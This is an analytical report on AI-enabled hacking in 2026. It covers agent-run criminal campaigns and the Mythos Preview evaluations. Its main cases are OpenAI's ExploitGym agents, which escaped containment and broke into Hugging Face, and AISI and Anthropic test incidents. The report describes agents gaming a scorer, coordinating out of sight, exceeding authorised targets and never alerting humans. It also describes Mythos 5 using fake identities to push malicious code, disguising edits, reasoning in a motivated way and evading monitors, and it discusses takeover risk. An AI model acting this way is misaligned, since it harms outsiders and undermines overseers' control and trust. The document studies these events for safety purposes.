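The number of targets per campaign barely rose, but the attackers were different. One activist got into at least 14 organisations, and two members of the Hunan group were undergraduates. The step Klein considered hardest had become much easier, because anyone could now download a ready-made framework for running attack agents. CyberScoop opened its coverage by reporting that state hackers had lost their skill advantage over lone criminals.

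Some attackers also deliberately caused correlated failures by using each break-in to reach many more victims. After breaking into one software supplier, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. The same intruder collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

Several groups ran their agents on AI accounts stolen from their victims, so the victims paid for the computing. The Russian group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. As a result, identifying a hacker's tools gains defenders less time than it used to.

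People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents stole and turned it into money. In several of the most serious cases a person directed every step, so an attack's autonomy is a poor measure of its harm. Anthropic also picked these cases because they were notable, so the activist's success against a third of the targets doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample, though they include only people who were caught. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

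The International AI Safety Report found in February 2026 that cyberattacks still needed people. Within months, some criminals were using agents to break into several victims' systems at once and steal data, for hours or days, with very little supervision. These attacks still needed people to start them and to profit from them. In July, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having chosen it as the target.

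All the hacking cases in Anthropic's September account involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The attackers did this damage without the strongest AI available, as we would expect from Carlini's argument about cheap and obedient models.

### Why smaller victims become worth attacking

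A criminal profits from an attack, on average, only if

chance of success × payment > cost of the attack

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack costs $20,000 in skilled labour and has a 5% chance of ending in a payment. The criminal breaks even at a ransom of $400,000, which rules out most small organisations. If agents cut the labour cost to a tenth, roughly what Klein's estimate of a ten-person team implies, the break-even ransom falls to $40,000, and a dental practice or a small charity becomes worth attacking. To raise it back to $400,000, defenders would have to reduce the chance of payment from 5% to 0.5%.

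This is Carlini's argument about phishing applied to break-ins, and Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in its September account.

The number of victims won't necessarily grow as fast as costs fall, because criminals still negotiate, collect the money and hide it themselves. If agents find 1,000 vulnerable organisations but a gang can handle only 50 negotiations, the other 950 may never receive a ransom demand, although the gang could sell its access to somebody else.

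Defenders gain from the same technology. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Defenders also have an advantage of scale, because one patch to a widely used program can protect everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker generally has to break into each target or a supplier they share. But the organisations that have just become worth attacking often have nobody on staff to install patches.

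### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models.

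Sceptics suspected that the claims about Mythos Preview were marketing. In June the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw, and writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

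The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did much better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain may be mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save time for the people checking the results.

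Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it and may have left little to find. Results from curl are weaker evidence about the neglected software in a small water company.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where an agent must carry out a whole attack from beginning to end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the test could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. That uncertainty matters a lot for judging the risk of catastrophe, because systems whose failure would kill many people are presumably better defended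 than the average company, though not always.

Mythos Preview had a seven-month lead in April, so if the earlier trend continued, other leading models would have matched its skill at writing exploits by about November 2026. The full interval for that estimate runs from July 2026 to May 2027.

### The warnings and October 2026

The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned in June that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Gizmodo reported the warning under a headline much stronger than that sentence, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*.

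On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter with a similar message. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarises it as a warning that organisations have only months to prepare. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the text of the letter, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. It also argues that defenders have a temporary advantage if they use AI to fix old weaknesses now. The letter gives no probabilities or damage estimates. Some signatories sell the AI tools that it urges everyone to adopt, a commercial interest that the government agencies did not have.

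Two months later, attacks did surge. Most of the 16 cyber response, technology and insurance firms surveyed by Reuters reported a dramatic rise in breaches in October, and many put the increase at 30 to 100%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Sygnia, an Israeli response firm, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. In Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), Marsh's Meredith Schnur attributes "a significant number" of them to AI.

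These firms profit from fear of hacking, and comparing one fortnight with another can be misleading. But a company that only wanted more business would not turn customers away, so the surge itself is hard to doubt. AI's share of it is less certain, because investigators often see what an intruder did without seeing which tools chose the steps. A count of incidents also doesn't measure how much each one cost.

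### The losses on record

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. It received more than 22,000, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That is less than 5% of the year's cybercrime losses. Investment scams accounted for about $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In most of these cases criminals used AI to deceive people, and few involved agents breaking into computers. Reported losses from all ransomware were a little over $32 million.

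The FBI warns that the AI total may be too low. This is likely, since victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote to them. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, far more than the few dollars per victim that Carlini expects. But people rarely report a loss of a few dollars to the FBI, so its data could not show that kind of harm even if it were common.

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, from October 2026, gives a much larger share. But "linked" could include a criminal who had a chatbot correct the grammar of an email, and the percentage can't be used to estimate the losses caused by agents.

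The biggest single loss is the $6 billion that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. BNN Bloomberg mentions the theft alongside a series of breaches attributed to AI tools, but that does not show that agents carried it out.

The evidence supports a level no higher than "substantial" for hacking campaigns in which the agents' actions have been documented. The ransom demands of 2025 belong at that level, and so does the breach that exposed about 200 companies, if each spent roughly $50,000 responding to it. AI-assisted crime as a whole reached "severe" in 2025, mainly through fraud. If investigators show that agents were essential to the Binance theft, which took place in a single day, agent hacking will have reached "severe" too.

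"Catastrophic" harm starts at $100 billion, or nearly 17 thefts the size of Binance's. Steady growth in ordinary crime could bring losses close to that. If the AI-related losses reported to the FBI doubled every year from 2025, they would total about $55 billion between 2026 and 2030, not counting losses that people don't report to the FBI.

To be catastrophic, a single attack would have to disable something that a large part of the economy shares and keep it disabled after engineers began restoring it. Stealing data or money would not be enough. To kill a million people, the attack would probably have to cut off essentials such as electricity and clean water across a large region for weeks. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware that destroyed data on computers around the world without AI. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, about a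 tenth of the catastrophic threshold.

Attackers' motives have also limited the damage so far. Extortionists need victims who can still pay, and spies prefer to go unnoticed. Governments that could do worse have to fear retaliation, and using agents does little to change that. Agents make more difference to small groups that want destruction for its own sake but have lacked the skill to cause it. None of Anthropic's published hacking cases involves such a group. The case that comes closest to physical danger involved an energy company, where extortionists claimed they could control the current in car chargers in customers' homes.

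## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In every hacking case that Anthropic published, a person started the attack. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, were taking a test in which OpenAI had told them to hack practice targets on its own computers. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

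The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It intended each agent to work alone in a closed environment without open internet access.

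The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises can't be solved through the intended flaw. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the exercise.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public version.

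### Two months of warnings

Similar behaviour had begun in May, during training on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files it could not open, and it tried to break through to the internet. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking others to share it. By 26 May agents had got onto the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both the access and the notes.

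On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal system, and OpenAI discovered the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company replaced the system with a clean copy, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating.

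Within about a day, agents had found another way out and resumed contact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### From 8 to 13 July

Late on 8 July an agent concluded that its exercise was impossible and posted a request for help where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

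The agents divided up the work. One with a lot of computing budget left gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. The agents also developed rules for shared tools, including a right to veto risky steps, but the rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to its plan and went ahead when none did.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's production systems, and hundreds of others stopped their own tasks to join them. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

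At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, including all 11 of the main coordinators the investigators identified. Something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but the investigators don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, most of which failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the attack very sophisticated, while Hugging Face stressed that the individual weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human could have exploited them. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents tried so many routes that they eventually found a series of ordinary weaknesses that together let them break in.

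### How the companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring. It then tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai instead. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced the break-in and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were.

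OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an alarm went off about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

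OpenAI halted the test soon after it began investigating the alarm, so the agents were fairly easy to stop once people knew what was happening. But people took 12 days from the first messages on 8 July to find out, and might have taken longer without the separate alarm on 19 July.

### What the agents were after

Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, according to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the investigation the day after its release. They therefore already had a way to get the answers, which casts doubt on the obvious explanation that they attacked Hugging Face to steal them. Hugging Face believed that explanation at first, as Schneier (2026) records in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, and OpenAI's August report still describes the attack mainly in those terms.

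The agents expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained those flags, an idea they had picked up from the paper that introduced ExploitGym. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks. Instead of submitting them, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face partly because it might hold records of earlier attempts that would reveal how the scoring worked.

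The investigators used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
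| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and the top two reasons often overlap, since an agent might read an old attempt to learn how it was scored. So the original explanation was more incomplete than wrong.

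Many of the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that the user had authorised only the practice target, and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part, while another kept going but decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When a third suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering.

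None of them alerted a person. Among roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting problems was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report them.

### The damage

Hugging Face said on 16 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. In a later timeline, which Schneier quotes, the company added that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

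OpenAI's August report gives the fullest account. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and limited internal data. They also copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one, where others could see them.

The damage to other firms seems to have been small. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that by late July OpenAI had found its agents had got into four accounts on four outside services. One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and the agents used that customer's application as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. At another, unnamed company, OpenAI found no harm beyond the misuse of one user's account. OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

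Neither company's account gives the total cost of the incident. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. OpenAI mobilised staff across the company, hired outside help and gave the independent investigators about $400,000 in computing credits. The total probably exceeds $1 million, which would place the incident just inside the "substantial" category on the expert survey's scale. Hugging Face's costs alone may count as "minor". Nobody was hurt, and "catastrophic" losses start at $100 billion.

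The damage was far below $1.4 billion, the upper limit for what Stix and colleagues call a deviation. But they also define a deviation as something people can easily contain, and this incident was not easily contained. OpenAI replaced a compromised system on 6 July, but a week later agents had administrator credentials for the new one. The incident combined low severity with high persistence, which their chart could not show.

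Agents with the same access but a different goal could have done much more. Developers build products on models they download from Hugging Face, so tampering with a popular model would be a clear way to make many products fail at once. On 13 July an agent changed some of Hugging Face's private source code and proposed merging it into the main version, but the change never reached the live service.

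Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, noticed that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud systems only as a simulation. That may show some caution, but destroying the servers also wouldn't have helped the agents learn how their test was scored. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if destruction helped them.

### What the investigators could and couldn't see

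Most of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from computing credits. They write that OpenAI shared data generously and, except where they note otherwise, removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, though. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they didn't examine the behaviour in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some of their wording, but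 they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' biggest practical problem was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read in six days. They had AI agents do much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators were slow to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with a harmless description. The investigators found no outright lies in the agents' work but are not confident that they would have caught one.

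The basic counts are fairly safe from this problem because they rest on the messages themselves, and Hugging Face independently recorded the attack. Claims that something rarely happened are weaker. For example, the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people depends on an AI reader recognising deception, and the one used here had a record of judging agents too charitably.

### More than halfway to a takeover

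Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion, writing for herself and not for METR. In typical publicly known cheating six months earlier, a single agent might edit the tests it had to pass or open a file of answers. She felt that July's events were more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents gaining control of the company that made them. She based this on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-running their projects were, and how much effort they put into deception. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep themselves running in secret, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months.

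Her view accounts well for how readily the agents joined in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands, but this is mostly because few agents ever found the board. The 90% figure is a much better measure of how willing the agents were to join, because it counts only those that had the chance.

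Cotra is also right that the agents had come to pursue more than their own scores. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their run and fail their exercise, because the results would help others cheat. Other agents sometimes pressed them to go ahead. An agent running out of budget might hand its notes to a successor, so a project could continue after the agents that started it had stopped.

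Her view fits the deception less well. The agents put great effort into misleading an automated scorer and made small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but the investigators found only rare and weak attempts to fool people. Cotra acknowledges this but replies that the agents could easily have aimed at people instead. The false entries did appear in the same records that investigators later read, which is a reason to trust such records less. But the agents' messages were full of open talk about cheating. Agents planning to seize control of a company would have had to hide that talk from its staff, and nobody has shown that these agents could have hidden it for long.

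The number of agents running at once was also partly OpenAI's choice. "More than halfway" is an impression, not a measurement. Agents that cheat together on a test have done some of what a takeover would require, but they would also have to beat people who know they are under attack. In July the agents worked for days before anyone at OpenAI realised what they were doing, so they faced little such resistance.

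### Bound to the task

The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws almost the opposite conclusion. He argues that animals evolved to protect themselves whatever else they are doing, whereas an AI agent has goals only within the task it is given. A chess program plays to win but does nothing to stop someone switching it off one move before checkmate. When Hugging Face's security team stepped in, he wrote, "that was the end of it," and he saw no evidence that the agents had resisted shutdown.

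The transcripts, which came out after he wrote this, support part of his case. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, one mistook the error for a sign of an overloaded server and decided to wait. Another told the others that its credentials no longer worked. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs, which is even harder to reconcile with a drive to survive.

But those volunteers are also a problem for Boudry's argument, because they gave up the task he says their goals were tied to. He is also wrong that the incident ended with the lockout. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July some running on another unreleased model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. These agents were also taking a test, so this doesn't necessarily show a wish to survive. But it shows that a project can continue after the agents that started it are gone, which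 would make it harder to shut down whatever the agents' motives.

The lack of resistance is weak evidence because most of the important agents stopped without warning on 12 July and had no opportunity to resist. Boudry still worries that such agents could imitate the human urge to survive, having learned from human writing, and he supports hard limits on agents that work alone for long periods.

Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) takes the July attack and two other recent incidents seriously, but argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful word because it makes software sound human. The same objection could apply to "altruism", the investigators' word for the volunteers' behaviour. OpenAI's plainer explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they carried the habit over to a channel that nobody had approved. If so, the agents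 could have cooperated without any loyalty to one another. But a habit that comes from ordinary training could easily turn up in the next model.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unusual combination of impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The evidence that impossible exercises mattered is strong, since 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from the 22% that no model had solved. When the company reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. In another check, an AI reviewer that customers can switch on would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

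These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in them, but a reduction that large would matter a great deal. Growth in the number of agents could still cancel it out. Companies also run many agents internally, for testing and research, without some of the protections their customers get, as OpenAI was doing in July.

The word "outlier" is harder to defend. The attempts to get around restrictions in May involved a spreadsheet and a missing data file, not a hacking test. OpenAI found that in one of the training runs behind the research model, the model probed forbidden systems more often as training went on, partly because this sometimes earned a reward. OpenAI also admits that it can't ensure every training task is solvable. An attack on this scale may have needed an unlucky combination of conditions, but those conditions are common in how companies train and test agents. According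 to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

The main disagreement is over whether these agents would have hidden from people, or resisted being shut down, if that had helped them pass their test. The most direct way to find out would be to give the same research model a test where those behaviors do help, but OpenAI has deactivated the model, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it.

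## The UK institute's test and the tens of thousands of episodes

The research model has been deactivated, so nobody can say how often it would repeat the Hugging Face attack. There is better evidence about frequency from a smaller incident in the same month. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a hacking test by the UK's AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI could still run the models afterwards, and it put them back in similar situations thousands of times.

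### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, with seven models and two networks. Like OpenAI, it switched off the models' hacking filters, but it gave the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious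 Code* (2026), Mythos 5 also called the problem an "honest mistake" while trying to put the malicious code back.

The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone, which makes the incident "negligible" on the expert survey's severity scale. It probably disrupted AISI more than anyone else. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. AISI also admits that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have accepted the code.

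Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in their 44 combined runs. Counting runs is better than dividing the 19 actions by all 122 runs, which would give a rate of about 16%, because most of the actions belonged to one agent's long campaign.

Even the 21% figure is uncertain, because with only 43 runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That range also assumes that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. AISI had also made a mistake in some of the instructions that made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. This probably encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but some went out of bounds even when their instructions were correct.

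### Telling the model that its target was real

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's attempt to find out what would have stopped the attack. The researchers recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with a simulator in place of the internet. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 clarifications to that summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

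The clarifications had no effect on the attack. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 carried on in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in only 3 of 25. ("Carrying on" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, after about four clarifications it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked when it went back to the task. Five of the other six models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although the result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

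Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 90% of its answers it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. In 12% it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulated world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the bad arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing the task, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

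AISI had not told its agents in July to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. The replay suggests that one more paragraph of instructions might have prevented much of the trouble. But the instruction still failed 3 times in 25, so it is a poor substitute for cutting the connection.

### Anthropic's own breaches

Anthropic had found the same problem in its own testing. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, that the company's first search had missed. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

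These agents did more damage than AISI's. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, downloaded the real company's users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. The Opus 4.7 breach probably counts as "minor" on the severity scale, since recovering records and dealing with a data breach can easily cost a company more than $10,000.

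Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding work, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's reruns once the evidence was unambiguous, but in AISI's replay even 16 clarifications were not enough, so it isn't clear how much evidence the model needs.

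The four incidents took place over seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, whereas AISI's nine in 43 is about one in five. Both figures can be right because they describe very different groups of runs. Anthropic's search deliberately included many tests unrelated to hacking, and only 9.2 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access in the first scan to justify a second look. The most useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests with a live connection, which must be far smaller still.

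The count of seven is also a minimum, because Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts and AI reviewers can be misled. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. AISI has also been reviewing its own old transcripts, and had scanned around 40,000 when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

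### Attack rates by model

To see whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on each one two to five times. Every challenge opened with a summary of failed attempts, which put some pressure on the models to try something else. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

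| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
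| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5, because Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. A more skilful model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because about three-quarters of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

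Newer models do not always attack less often. Among Anthropic's models the attack rate fell steeply after Mythos 5, but among OpenAI's it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had reported the increase in September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), after testing Astra before its public release.

### Better behaviour or better detection of tests

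The fall among Anthropic's models may have occurred because they became better behaved or because they became better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better training.

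Anthropic published its own independent analysis of the incident on 23 October, the same day as AISI's. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct of Mythos 5 "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, it also suggests that improved training may have contributed to the newer models' lower rates. Anthropic has some evidence for this from its September study, in which adding more training exercises on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. That makes a real improvement plausible but can't show how much of the drop from 60% to 1% was real.

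In another test, Anthropic recreated a hacking challenge whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1% and 0.3%. Both newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but their rates differed at least thirtyfold between the two, even though the tests were broadly similar. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would take such actions elsewhere.

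GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite difficulty, because it might attack less often if it thought real people were involved. In 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was receiving were fabricated. AISI replies that the attacks were outside Astra's instructions even in a simulated world. The agent in July also wrongly described its target as simulated, so the researchers want testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, whatever the model writes about simulations. This is sensible advice for deciding what to fix, but the 32% figure still does not predict how often Astra will attack people.

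### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her anonymous sources expected the total to grow.

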